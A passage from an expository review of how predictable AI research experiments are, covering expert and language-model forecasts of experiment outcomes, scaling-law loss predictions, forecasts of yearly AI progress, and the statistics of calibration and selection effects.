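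This limit is 3 percent for the two-day run, 10 to 20 percent for Bing, and about half for Gallego's runs. In the AutoSOTA logs it rose from 30 percent in the first two iterations to 43 percent later, even though the success rate fell, because results are hardest to predict from the success rate alone when about half of the changes work. A project may therefore become less predictable as its easy improvements run out, then more predictable once almost nothing helps. Log scores follow the same pattern: a forecaster who gave every change in Karpathy's run a 3 percent chance of working would have scored about 0.2 bits per change, compared with 1 bit for a forecaster who gave even odds to every change in Gallego's runs.

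This limit applies only to the direction of the result. An agent discards both a change that raises the loss slightly and a change that ruins the model, so a count of discards does not distinguish between them. Many logs also contain the scores, so an analyst could predict that each new score will fall within a stated margin of the usual recent range, then count the exceptions, including sudden collapses and unusually large gains. But these would be departures from a simple rule and not necessarily surprises to the researcher, who might have expected a collapse after deliberately trying something extreme.

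Successful changes can also be predictable. VentureBeat describes a network of 35 agents that ran 333 experiments in one night. Within 17 hours the agents had rediscovered several standard techniques that a specialist would have expected to help, including RMSNorm, a common way of keeping the numbers inside a network in a stable range. The first improvement on Karpathy's chart came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. When Ji and Ding later ran the same kind of loop, reducing the batch size produced the largest single improvement. The benefit may have surprised Karpathy, but anyone who had read his log could have predicted it in Ji and Ding's run.

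After the run, Karpathy said he was impressed that the agent had found oversights he had missed in two decades of work. His remark was about the run as a whole. He does not seem to have recorded beforehand how many improvements he expected, so we can't tell whether 20 was far outside the range he expected or near the top of it.

An analyst can partly make up for missing predictions by hiding the results of old experiments and asking someone to predict them. Ji and Ding did this with 366 pairs of changes from the AutoSOTA logs. They asked three language models which change in each pair would help more, and counted an answer only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the changes. The models were right in 82.8 percent of the counted cases early in a project, but in only 56.9 percent after three or more successful changes, which is little better than guessing.

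Accuracy on the late cases rose to 83.5 percent when Ji and Ding also showed the models what had happened to similar changes earlier in the same project. The number of surprises in a log therefore depends heavily on how much of the earlier log the forecaster has seen. Ji and Ding caution that early and late decisions may differ in other ways, such as how much room for improvement remains. Their results also describe what a language model would have expected, and the original agent or a human expert may have expected something different.

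Recording the forecast before the run avoids having to reconstruct it afterward. In *rTaste* (2026), six leading language models each read a recent paper on language processing and proposed small follow-up experiments. For every experiment, the model set a threshold and forecast whether the result would pass it. A separate program then attempted all the experiments, regardless of how promising the model thought they were, so selecting which ones to run could not distort the results. A log like this can show how often results contradicted the forecasts, and by how much. However, each condition ran only once, so some of the contradictions may be noise.

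## Evidence from experts who predicted results in advance

Several groups have asked experts to predict results they had not seen, then counted how many predictions were right. This avoids hindsight bias, but selection is still a problem because someone has to choose which results to ask about.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) ran a test close to everyday deep learning research. (Jiaxin Wen, who led it, is not the Wen behind the optimizer re-test.) Specialists read descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its own rules, and had to say which had scored better on a set of benchmarks.

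The 25 specialists were mostly researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Five of them judged the pairs of ideas in each of five topics, including reasoning and AI agents. Each topic had 6 to 12 pairs, for a total of 45. The specialists had written 18.6 papers on average, and 68 percent had published on the topic they judged. They spent about nine minutes on each pair.

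A majority vote of the five specialists picked the better idea in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 percent, about the same as chance. With 45 pairs, the standard error is √(0.489 × 0.511 / 45), or about 7.5 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 34 to 64 percent. The specialists could therefore be somewhat better than chance, but they are very unlikely to be right three-quarters of the time.

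They did not agree with each other much either. On average, 75.1 percent of individual answers matched the majority. Five people tossing coins would match it 69 percent of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

Wen and colleagues also calculated a score of 60.0 percent by keeping only the best specialist on each topic. They chose these specialists after seeing the results on the same pairs, so luck inflates the score. If five people guessed the winners of nine pairs by tossing coins, the best of them would get 69 percent right on average, so the 60.0 percent is no evidence that any specialist could reliably pick winners.

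### What the 45 pairs leave out

All the ideas came from papers at leading AI conferences, and both ideas in a pair came from the results of the same paper. Ideas that someone tried and dropped are missing. The researchers also used a language model to filter out papers on "rethinking" or "understanding" a topic, which often report that a popular method works less well than people thought.

Wen and colleagues then removed every tie and every pair with results on fewer than three benchmarks. Without ties, nobody could earn credit for predicting that two methods would do equally well, which is common in practice. For example, 4 of the 16 written conclusions in Marin's log reported no major difference. In the remaining pairs, the winner was whichever idea did better on more benchmarks, by any margin, so some pairs may have been close enough for noise to decide.

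The 45 pairs may also have been harder than the rest. The paper's introduction calls them a challenging subset, although its account of the method mentions only sampling by topic. A language model the team trained for the task was right on 77 percent of the full test set of 1,585 pairs but only 64.4 percent of these 45.

Selection of this kind can make experts look much worse than they are. Suppose researchers consider 100 comparisons, and 70 of them are so lopsided that a specialist would predict 95 percent correctly. The other 30 are close, and the specialist can only guess. The specialist's accuracy over all 100 is 81.5 percent. But if nobody runs or publishes the lopsided ones, the specialist will score 50 percent on a test drawn from published papers.

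The specialists' error rate of 51.1 percent does not measure how often the results surprised them, even for these 45 pairs, because they had to choose one idea and could not say how sure they were. Someone who thinks the odds are even and has to guess will be wrong half the time without being surprised, since either outcome scores 1 bit. The specialists were also outsiders who had read two summaries, while the researchers who ran the experiments had probably seen pilot runs. The test does suggest that reading about two publishable ideas is seldom enough to tell which will perform better.

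### Knowing which results are predictable

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) collected 405 questions from studies in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Each question describes an experiment, and respondents predict its outcome by choosing from a list, writing an answer, or giving a number, which must fall within an accepted range. A separate group of experts answered the questions and rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without doing the experiment.

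These experts were right only about 20 percent of the time, but they were quite good at recognizing which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80 percent on those they rated most predictable.

The experts' average accuracy, 80 percent in the most predictable group and at most 20 percent overall, limits how large that group can have been. If x is the group's share of the answers and the experts were right on at least 5 percent of the others, then 0.80x + 0.05(1 − x) ≤ 0.20, so x is at most 20 percent. In 100 similar experiments, the experts would consider at most about 20 highly predictable, and they would be wrong on about 4 of those 20.

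These 4 confident mistakes are the clearest surprises, because an expert who calls a result unpredictable and then guesses wrong had no firm expectation to contradict. The experts gave wrong answers to about 80 percent of the questions, but at most about 4 percent were wrong answers they had rated most predictable. That share would be higher if it included moderately confident mistakes.

The error rate among confident predictions matters most when deciding which experiments to skip, because a sensible researcher would still run those whose results seem unpredictable. Suppose two forecasters are both right 20 percent of the time, but one has the experts' ability to recognize predictable results, while the other's confidence is unrelated to accuracy. If each skips the 20 experiments they feel surest about, the first makes 4 mistakes and the second makes 16. Sehwag and colleagues found that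 language models were like the second forecaster, because they were right about 20 percent of the time regardless of their confidence.

The figures themselves do not transfer to deep learning. Sehwag and colleagues wanted questions hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones, which lowers everyone's accuracy. The 80 percent may also rest on a fairly small number of answers, and the experts may have found multiple-choice questions more predictable simply because the right answer was listed. Wen and colleagues asked their specialists for a choice and a reason but not how confident they were, so their test can't show whether AI researchers also know which results they can predict.

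### Forecast collections in social science

Social scientists have collected far more expert forecasts than AI researchers have. In a 2018 study, *Predicting Experimental Results*, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives. The experts' average forecast was close to the real results and more accurate than 96 percent of the individual experts. Neither academic rank nor citations were related to accuracy.

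DellaVigna, Pope and the economist Eva Vivalt then argued in *Predict science to improve science* (2019) that researchers should collect such forecasts routinely. Forecasts record what experts believed before hindsight makes a result seem obvious, so they show how much the result changed those beliefs. They can also make a null result worth publishing, if experts had expected a large effect, and can help researchers choose which treatments to test. The three economists helped set up the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post planned studies and other people predict the results.

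In *Forecasting Social Science* (2025), DellaVigna and Vivalt reviewed the platform's first 100 projects, which had attracted more than 50,000 forecasts. Of these projects, 66 had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, as they did in DellaVigna and Linos's survey about nudges, but studies with higher average forecasts tended to have larger effects. Specialists in a field were no more accurate than other forecasters.

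More confident forecasters were less accurate, which seems to conflict with *SciPredict*. Both findings may be true, because a person can be good at telling which questions are predictable even if the most confident people are overconfident. If so, a laboratory that wanted to skip experiments would do better to ask each forecaster which results are predictable than to trust the most confident forecaster.

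The platform's record is also selective, because researchers choose which studies to post and have more reason to post those whose results they think will interest people. But they post studies before the results are known, so a surprising outcome can't be the reason a study is included. This makes the platform a better source than the emergent misalignment survey.

### Predicting the loss of a large training run

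The most predictable result in deep learning is probably the loss of a large language model trained with a familiar recipe. For a language model, loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. As developers increase the computing power used for training, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. A common form is

L = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C is the number of computing operations in training, and E is a floor that no amount of training can get below. Developers train a series of small models, find the values of E, A and α that best fit their losses, and calculate the loss of a much larger model. In the invented example below, the floor is 1.70, and the part of the loss above it shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase in computing.

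| Training operations | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.60 | 3.30 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.20 | 2.90 |
| 10²¹ | 0.90 | 2.60 |
| 10²² (forecast) | 0.68 | 2.38 |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 0.51 | 2.21 |

Marin, the open project with the public log, has tested this method with forecasts it registered before training. Its model page *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* reports that the team used small runs to predict the loss of a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 1/300 of the large run's compute and was within 0.2 percent of the actual loss.

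Percentage errors in loss can look impressively small because the floor makes up so much of the total. In the example, a forecaster who predicted no improvement beyond 10²¹ operations would be wrong by only 18 percent. But Marin's forecast was also precise relative to the predicted improvement. Its error of 0.2 percent on a loss of 2.21 is about 0.004, or roughly a hundredth of the predicted fall from 2.60.

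The team also preregistered a loss of 2.252 for a different kind of model, which uses only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters for any one token. The run used about 10²³ operations, as many as the 25-billion-parameter run. Liang announced about a month after the launch that it had finished. The loss was lower than predicted, which is good for the model but still a forecasting error. Whether it was a surprise depends on the forecast's margin of error, which a single predicted number does not include.

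Forecasts like these can save a developer some large runs. When choosing between two recipes, the developer can compare their curves at small sizes and train only the one predicted to do better at full size. Marin still had to do its large runs, because the point of a large run is to produce the model.

Extrapolating a curve from small training runs to a large one works only if the recipe behaves the same way at both sizes. When Marin scaled up an existing recipe to 32 billion parameters, training went as expected for about 70,000 steps, apart from many more sudden jumps in the loss than before, and then became unstable. The curve predicts how well a stable run will do but gives little warning that a run will break down. Similarly, the transformer change that passed its re-test in a small model failed in a larger one.

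### Loss and performance on particular tasks

Performance on the tasks people want models for, such as answering questions or writing programs, is harder to predict than loss. Marin reports that accuracy on many tests stays near random guessing in models trained with fewer than about 10²¹ operations, even as the probability these models assign to correct answers rises smoothly.

The scoring rule explains the difference. Suppose three models of increasing size assign probabilities of 15, 22 and 29 percent to the correct answer on a multiple-choice question, while the most likely wrong answer stays at 27 percent. The probability of the correct answer rises steadily, but only the third model gets the question right. Someone who looked only at right and wrong answers would have seen no progress before the third model.

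Marin therefore forecasts accuracy in two steps. It first predicts the probabilities from the amount of computing, then converts them into accuracy using a curve fitted to other developers' models. An error in the first step carries over into the second. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) argues that predicting the probabilities first is unnecessary. It found that a simple curve can predict accuracy on several popular tests directly from the amount of computing used in training, provided the ratio of training text to model size stays fixed.

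*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) is more skeptical of simple curves, because average loss combines the model's errors on every piece of text and can hide the changes that matter for one task, and because different tasks improve in different ways. Its method trains a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and the separate losses on individual tokens. These findings can all be right, since larger models do better on most popular tests. The Inverse Scaling Prize deliberately collected tasks on which larger models do worse, and a curve fitted to small models would have failed badly on some of them.

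Loss also leaves out much of how developers now train models. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning, so a forecaster would have had no reason to expect it from the losses alone.

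### Forecasts of a whole year's progress

Forecasts of overall AI progress have recently been much less accurate than forecasts of loss. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

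Todd's forecasts are useful because he made some of them formally, for a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. He predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had already solved 40 percent by the end of 2025, and it reached 94 percent by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. By his count, three of his forecasts were within the range he had given, and the other two were far too low.

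The largest miss concerned unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, so the outcome counted as 3.8 bits of surprise under his forecast.

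Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores grow. On the curve he describes, a rise from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, so a model with a low score can be closer to a high score than it seems.

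Other forecasts were too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they would take a person. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI reported from its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google reported. A forecaster could therefore underestimate AI's benchmark scores and overestimate its performance on real work in the same year.

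Even loss became hard to predict over a longer period. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining losses, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analysed it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) used the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Someone who had extended the old trend for nine months from February 2026 would have expected a fall of less than 0.02, but the new trend gives almost 0.12.

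A change this large is unlikely to be noise, but the exact factor of seven is less certain, because METR's analysts fitted two straight lines after seeing the data and few of the 13 models came after the bend. Broader measures of capability did not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers, which might explain the mismatch.

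### Why predictable runs can add up to an unpredictable year

For a given training recipe, a scaling law predicts a model's loss from the amount of computing used. Progress over a year also depends on which recipes people discover, how much computing they buy and when they release the results. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong argues that such factors explain the bend in OpenAI's losses. In this user's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once and used computing capacity that it had previously been unable to use. If so, OpenAI's staff could have predicted the loss of each new model shortly before training it, even though outsiders who extended the old trend were badly wrong.

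Small errors can also add up when they share a cause. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 changes in a year, and a forecaster correctly gives each one a 3 percent chance of helping. If the results are independent, good and bad luck will mostly cancel out, and the number of improvements will be close to 30, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 5.

Now suppose the true rate is 6 percent, perhaps because the researchers have a better source of ideas than the forecaster realizes. The mistake would be hard to notice in any single run. Predicting "no improvement" every time would be right 94 percent of the time instead of 97, and using the wrong probability would worsen the average log score by only about 0.02 bits. But the year would bring about 60 improvements instead of 30. If each one makes training 2 percent faster and the gains multiply, training would be 3.3 times as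 fast by the end of the year, rather than the 1.8 times the forecaster expected.

Todd's list probably contains shared errors of this kind. The same few models produced the mathematics and programming results and much of the revenue, so one mistake about how fast those models would improve could make many forecasts too low at once. Counting each miss as a separate surprise would overstate the amount of independent evidence.

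Missed forecasts of yearly progress therefore can't be converted into a surprise rate for experiments. The forecaster in the example would have expected only half the improvements the laboratory found that year, but been wrong about only 6 percent of its runs.

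## Evidence from language models that predict experiments

An expert needs several minutes to judge each experiment, so tests of human forecasters have been small. Language models answer faster, and researchers can ask them about every experiment in a log, including the dull ones. The models read the plan but not the result, which prevents hindsight bias as long as the result was not in their training data. Some researchers also re-ran a sample of experiments to measure the noise. These studies give a less filtered estimate of the rate of surprise than famous results or published papers do. However, they measure what surprises a language model, which may differ from what surprises a person.

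### Predicting the effect of a change

Bansal and colleagues started with a working program for each of eight small tasks, such as recognising dog breeds or estimating taxi fares. Three language models proposed and made 288 changes to these programs. The researchers asked for half of the changes to improve the score, and for the rest to worsen it while still being something a competent researcher might try in good faith. Five models then read each program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score.

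Asking for bad ideas as well as good ones gave a fairly even mix of gains and losses. It probably also made the test easier, because ideas that differ widely in quality are easier to tell apart than ideas that were all meant to be improvements.

The models that proposed the changes were often wrong about their effects. Among changes meant to improve the score, 88 percent of Claude Fable 5.1's did so, compared with 62 percent of GPT-6 Astra's and 52 percent of those from Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. Between 15 and 27 percent of the changes meant to worsen the score improved it. Roughly 43 percent of all the changes were improvements, so always predicting a worse score would have been right about 57 percent of the time. Kimi K3 predicted the right direction for 69 percent of the changes, and Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five models, did so for 82 percent.

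The models were less good at predicting the size of a change. The researchers measured this with R², which is 0 when predictions and results are unrelated and 1 when they lie exactly on a straight line. Opus 5.5 averaged 0.49 and Kimi K3 only 0.13, but scores varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 scored 0.94 for a program that detects abusive comments and 0.39 for the one that recognises dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.81.

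Some large effects were easy to foresee. One task was to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeeded, and Fable 5.1 proposed telling the program whether the giver's username was known. A known username means that somebody gave a pizza, so the score rose by 2.75 standard deviations of the results on that task. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96. But in the dog breed task, Opus 5.5 got the direction wrong. GPT-6 Astra deliberately proposed a bad idea, a tenfold stronger penalty on large weights in the starting classifier. Opus 5.5 predicted a drop of 1.29 standard deviations, and the score rose by 1.00.

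Each change ran only once, so nobody knows how much of the error is noise. In a separate test, two models each implemented the same 66 ideas, and 58 pairs of results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. This is weak evidence that noise is small, because 25 of the pairs had identical scores, which suggests that many of the programs used a fixed seed. Two runs with the same seed can agree even if a new seed would change the result.

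### Whether the models underestimate large changes

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models systematically underestimate how much a change will matter. They base this on the slope of the best-fit line for predictions as a function of results. Perfect predictions would have a slope of 1, but the slope for Opus 5.5 was 0.61. When a change raised the score by 2 standard deviations, the model had typically predicted a rise of about 1.2.

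This does not show underestimation, because a calibrated forecaster would also have a slope below 1. For numerical forecasts, calibration means that whenever the forecaster predicts a gain of a certain size, the real gains average that size. Let P be the predicted change and A the actual one. Var stands for variance, a measure of spread, and Cov for covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. The two statistics are:

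slope = Cov(P, A) / Var(A)

R² = Cov(P, A)² / (Var(P) × Var(A))

If the forecaster is calibrated, A equals P plus an error that is uncorrelated with P, so Cov(P, A) equals Var(P). The formulas for the slope and R² then both reduce to Var(P) / Var(A), so the slope equals R².

A calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49, so it would have predicted only about 1.0 for the changes that turned out to be worth 2. Opus 5.5 predicted 1.2, which was too high by that standard. A researcher who has a prediction and wants to know what will happen needs the slope of the other line, which fits the results as a function of the predictions. That slope equals R² divided by the first slope, and it would be 1 for a calibrated forecaster.

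| Model | R² | Slope of predictions on results | Slope of results on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

All five models exaggerated the effects of the changes. For each extra standard deviation of gain that Opus 5.5 predicted, the real gain rose by only about 0.8 standard deviations. Noise in the results cannot explain this, because it lowers R² and the first slope by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 0.80. The 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.05 if the 269 changes are independent, though a few extreme results could strongly influence it.

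Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that judging forecasts by extreme results is misleading. They simulated 10,000 results and two forecasters. One made the best possible use of the available information and had an average error of 0.64. The other added 2.5 to each of those forecasts and had an average error of 2.51. On the largest 5 percent of results, however, the second forecaster had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35. Public debate often selects cases in this way. After the 2008 financial crisis, much attention went to economists who had predicted it, a group that would have included anyone who predicted a crisis every year.

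Selecting large results also inflates the rate of surprise. Suppose a calibrated forecaster has an R² of 0.49 and the results follow a bell curve. The forecaster's 90 percent intervals miss 10 percent of all results, but about 52 percent of those more than 2 standard deviations above the average. The miss rate is higher because these large results average 2.4 standard deviations above the average, while the forecasts for them average only 1.2. Celebrated results are mostly large, so a list of them would greatly overstate how often even this forecaster is surprised.

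*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) addresses this problem by grouping the cases by forecast and averaging the results within each group. For example, a laboratory could take all the experiments with a predicted gain of around 1 point and check whether the real gains averaged 1 point. Grouping by forecast is safe because the forecaster knew the forecast in advance but could not have known which results would be extreme.

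### Prediction error and the noise floor

Jaffe and Sherburn tested predictions against a measured level of noise. They took 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four research tasks, some by human experts and some by AI models. For each experiment, the predicting model received the task, the plan for the experiment, and the plans and scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt, then predicted the score.

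Scores on different tasks have different scales, so Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the attempt. If the scores had changed by 2 points on average, a prediction that was off by 1 point counted as an error of 0.5. They also capped every error at 2 so that a few very large errors would not dominate the average.

| Forecaster | Average scaled error |
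|---|---|
| Repeats the last score | 0.608 |
| Repeats the best score so far | 0.561 |
| Knows the true average score of every experiment | 0.211 |

The last row is the noise floor, which Jaffe and Sherburn estimated by repeating 24 experiments. They report that models have closed half the gap between the first row and the last, which puts the models' error at about 0.41. Using the best score so far as the prediction is as simple as the rule in the first row and has a lower error. Measured from that baseline, models have closed about 43 percent of the gap to the noise floor.

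The true floor is probably higher than 0.211, because the estimate leaves out slight variations in how a programmer carries out the same plan. If the floor were 0.30, models would already have closed nearly two-thirds of the gap from the first row.

The average error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted an S-shaped curve to this trend and project that models will have closed 90 percent of the gap by October 2030, with a 95 percent interval from October 2029 to December 2031. They assumed that models will eventually reach the noise floor and fixed the lower end of the curve there, so they estimated only the timing.

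These figures do not show how often large surprises happen. Because of the cap, a result that differs from the prediction by ten times the usual change counts the same as one that differs by twice the usual change. The test also leaves out failed experiments, which may surprise researchers most.

Stopping a training run early can save much of its cost. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* had forecasters predict the rest of the curve for each of 682 training runs, given the first 20 percent, the settings and a description. Forecasts were scored on a scale where repeating the last value earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 1. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, but a curve-fitting program that did not use the settings or description scored 0.62. The language models had a bigger advantage on the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, where the best one scored 0.43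 and the best curve fitter in the main comparison scored 0.13.

Knowing how training works helps most when the early curve doesn't indicate which run will do better. In one set of runs, a code change took effect only after the part of the run that forecasters saw. Given a description of the change, two models picked the better run in all 36 pairs, while choosing whichever run was ahead at that point was right 46 percent of the time. But none of the methods could reliably identify runs that would later fail. The late instability in Marin's 32-billion-parameter run suggests that such failures can be unexpected and expensive.

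### How much past records help

A forecaster can look accurate just by knowing the usual scores on a task. In *MLE-World*, statistics about each task were enough to predict many of the scores. A harder test is to predict which of several changes to the same program will help most.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models this harder test, using records of 2,653 of the researchers' own experiments. The experiments took about 172,000 hours of chip time and came from nine research settings, each with its own model, training data and starting recipe. The records came directly from these runs, so no journal had filtered them.

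The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and real gains put the experiments in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Over five settings, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 without any records and 0.77 when it could read the results of other experiments from the same setting. If the gains follow a bell curve, it ranked about 68 percent of pairs of experiments correctly without records and about 79 percent with them.

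Records from other settings helped less, but in a separate comparison of five pretraining settings they still raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. Access to records mattered more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues compared 13 models in one setting, and the worst model with records did slightly better than the best model without them. Opus 5's correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 when it thought much longer, but it reached 0.89 when the model had records and used the lowest level of effort.

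The surprise rate for a model that starts without records will overstate the rate for the same model after a few months in the laboratory.

Records of similar experiments can mislead a forecaster who ignores the differences between settings. Wang and colleagues tested a variant of the Muon optimizer on Nanochat, a starting recipe that already used Muon. A simple program that averages the results of the most similar past changes predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte (a measure of loss), because most of those changes had helped in other settings. The variant instead made the model worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, had predicted that it would be worse by 0.035.

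A lower average error does not guarantee better choices. In a setting about making a model run faster, records reduced Opus 5's average error from 13.2 to 1.3 tokens per second. But when Wang and colleagues had each method choose 3 experiments out of 16, Opus 5's best choice fell short of the best available by an average of 2.5 tokens per second, compared with 1.6 for the simple averaging program.

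### Choosing between two ideas

Wen and colleagues compared their specialists with a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 pairs of published ideas and their results. Before answering, the system searched for related earlier papers and read summaries of them. It scored 64.4 percent on the specialists' 45 pairs and 77 percent on the full test set.

Without this training, GPT-4.1 and several other models scored around 50 percent, and Wen and colleagues conclude that they did no better than guessing. This conclusion is hard to judge because the researchers asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the pair as wrong if the answer changed. A model that picked at random each time would score 25 percent under this rule. A score of about 50 percent could therefore mean no ability, or some ability combined with many inconsistent answers.

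All of these pairs came from published papers, so Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 unpublished pairs. Human experts and an AI system had proposed the ideas for an earlier study, and researchers had spent over 100 hours on average carrying out each one. The trained system correctly predicted whether the idea would beat a standard method in 21 of the 33 pairs, or 63.6 percent. With so few pairs, the 95 percent interval runs from about 47 to 80 percent. The system may be less accurate on unpublished ideas, or the lower score may be due to chance.

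Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, also asked language models only which of two programs was better, because they had found the models unreliable at predicting exact scores. They took 1,000 pairs from the logs of an automated research agent. The right answer was the program that led to the higher score after the agent had developed both further, so the models had to judge an idea's potential as well as its immediate result.

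| Test | Pairs | Treatment of unclear cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, published ideas | 1,585 | ties removed | 77% |
| Wen and colleagues, unpublished ideas | 33 | ties removed | 64% |
| Foster and colleagues, reading only | 1,000 | near-ties removed | 65–69% |
| Foster and colleagues, with pilot runs | 1,000 | near-ties removed | 79–84% |
| Ji and Ding, without past results | 366 | inconsistent answers left out | 78% |

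All these tests leave out some of the hardest cases, such as near-ties, and including them would have lowered the forecasters' scores. Removing near-ties is reasonable if noise would decide them. But a researcher about to start a run does not know whether the result will be a near-tie, so the error rate in practice will be higher than in the table.

In Foster and colleagues' test, the predicting model could design and carry out small pilot runs before answering. Five minutes of pilot runs raised its accuracy in choosing the right program to 79 percent, and four hours raised it to 84 percent. Some runs were misleading because the model had simplified the programs to save time. For example, training on a sample of the data gave less reliable answers than training on all of it.

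### Predictions inside a research loop

A predictor can help a researcher choose experiments even if many of its predictions are wrong. Bansal and colleagues calculate that if gains follow a bell curve, the idea with the highest predicted gain will achieve on average √R² of the best idea's gain, with both measured relative to the average idea. Opus 5.5 has an R² of 0.49, so its top pick would achieve on average 70 percent of the best idea's gain.

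Foster and colleagues tested two predictors in an automated research agent that had 24 hours on one chip for each of 20 tasks. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate programs and ran only the one the predictor ranked highest. The average score rose from 0.684 without a predictor to 0.711 with one that only read the candidates, and to 0.729 with one that also made five-minute pilot runs. The agent matched its 24-hour score without a predictor in 14.9 hours with the first predictor and 15.5 hours with the second.

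For comparison, Foster and colleagues ran every candidate and kept the best, without counting the extra time. This simulated perfect foresight about the next step and raised the average score to 0.748. The two predictors achieved about 42 and 70 percent of that improvement. Other sources of luck still mattered a lot, since in random pairs of runs, the one with a predictor beat the one without it only about 59 percent of the time.

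Ji and Ding separated the benefit of having more ideas from the benefit of choosing among them. They used Karpathy's autoresearch loop, with 100 experiments per attempt and five attempts for each version. When the agent proposed one idea at a time, it reduced the model's loss by 7.1 percent. When it proposed five and ran the first, the reduction was 6.9 percent, so extra ideas alone did not help. When a predictor chose which of the five to run, the reduction was 8.4 percent, and it rose to 10.7 percent when the predictor could also see the results of similar past changes.

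Past results probably helped because prediction becomes harder as a project goes on. In Ji and Ding's test on old logs, the models became much less accurate after several successful changes, yet they gave a consistent answer more often, for 85 percent of the late pairs compared with 76 percent of the early ones. Consistent but wrong answers rose from about 13 percent of early pairs to about 37 percent of late ones. When the models were given the results of similar past changes, the late figure fell back to about 13 percent.

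A researcher who trusted the predictor because of its early record would later have skipped many good experiments. Giving the models only the relevant parts of the project's history raised late accuracy to 83.5 percent, compared with 71 percent when they had the entire history. Adding the recorded reasons for past failures made the predictions slightly worse.

### Overestimates among the chosen proposals

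Choosing the experiments with the highest predicted gains creates a selection effect of its own. A predicted gain can be high because the experiment is good or because the predictor overrates it, so overrated experiments are overrepresented at the top of the list. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The optimizer's curse* that the chosen option should be expected to fall short of its estimate even if the estimates are unbiased. In their example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

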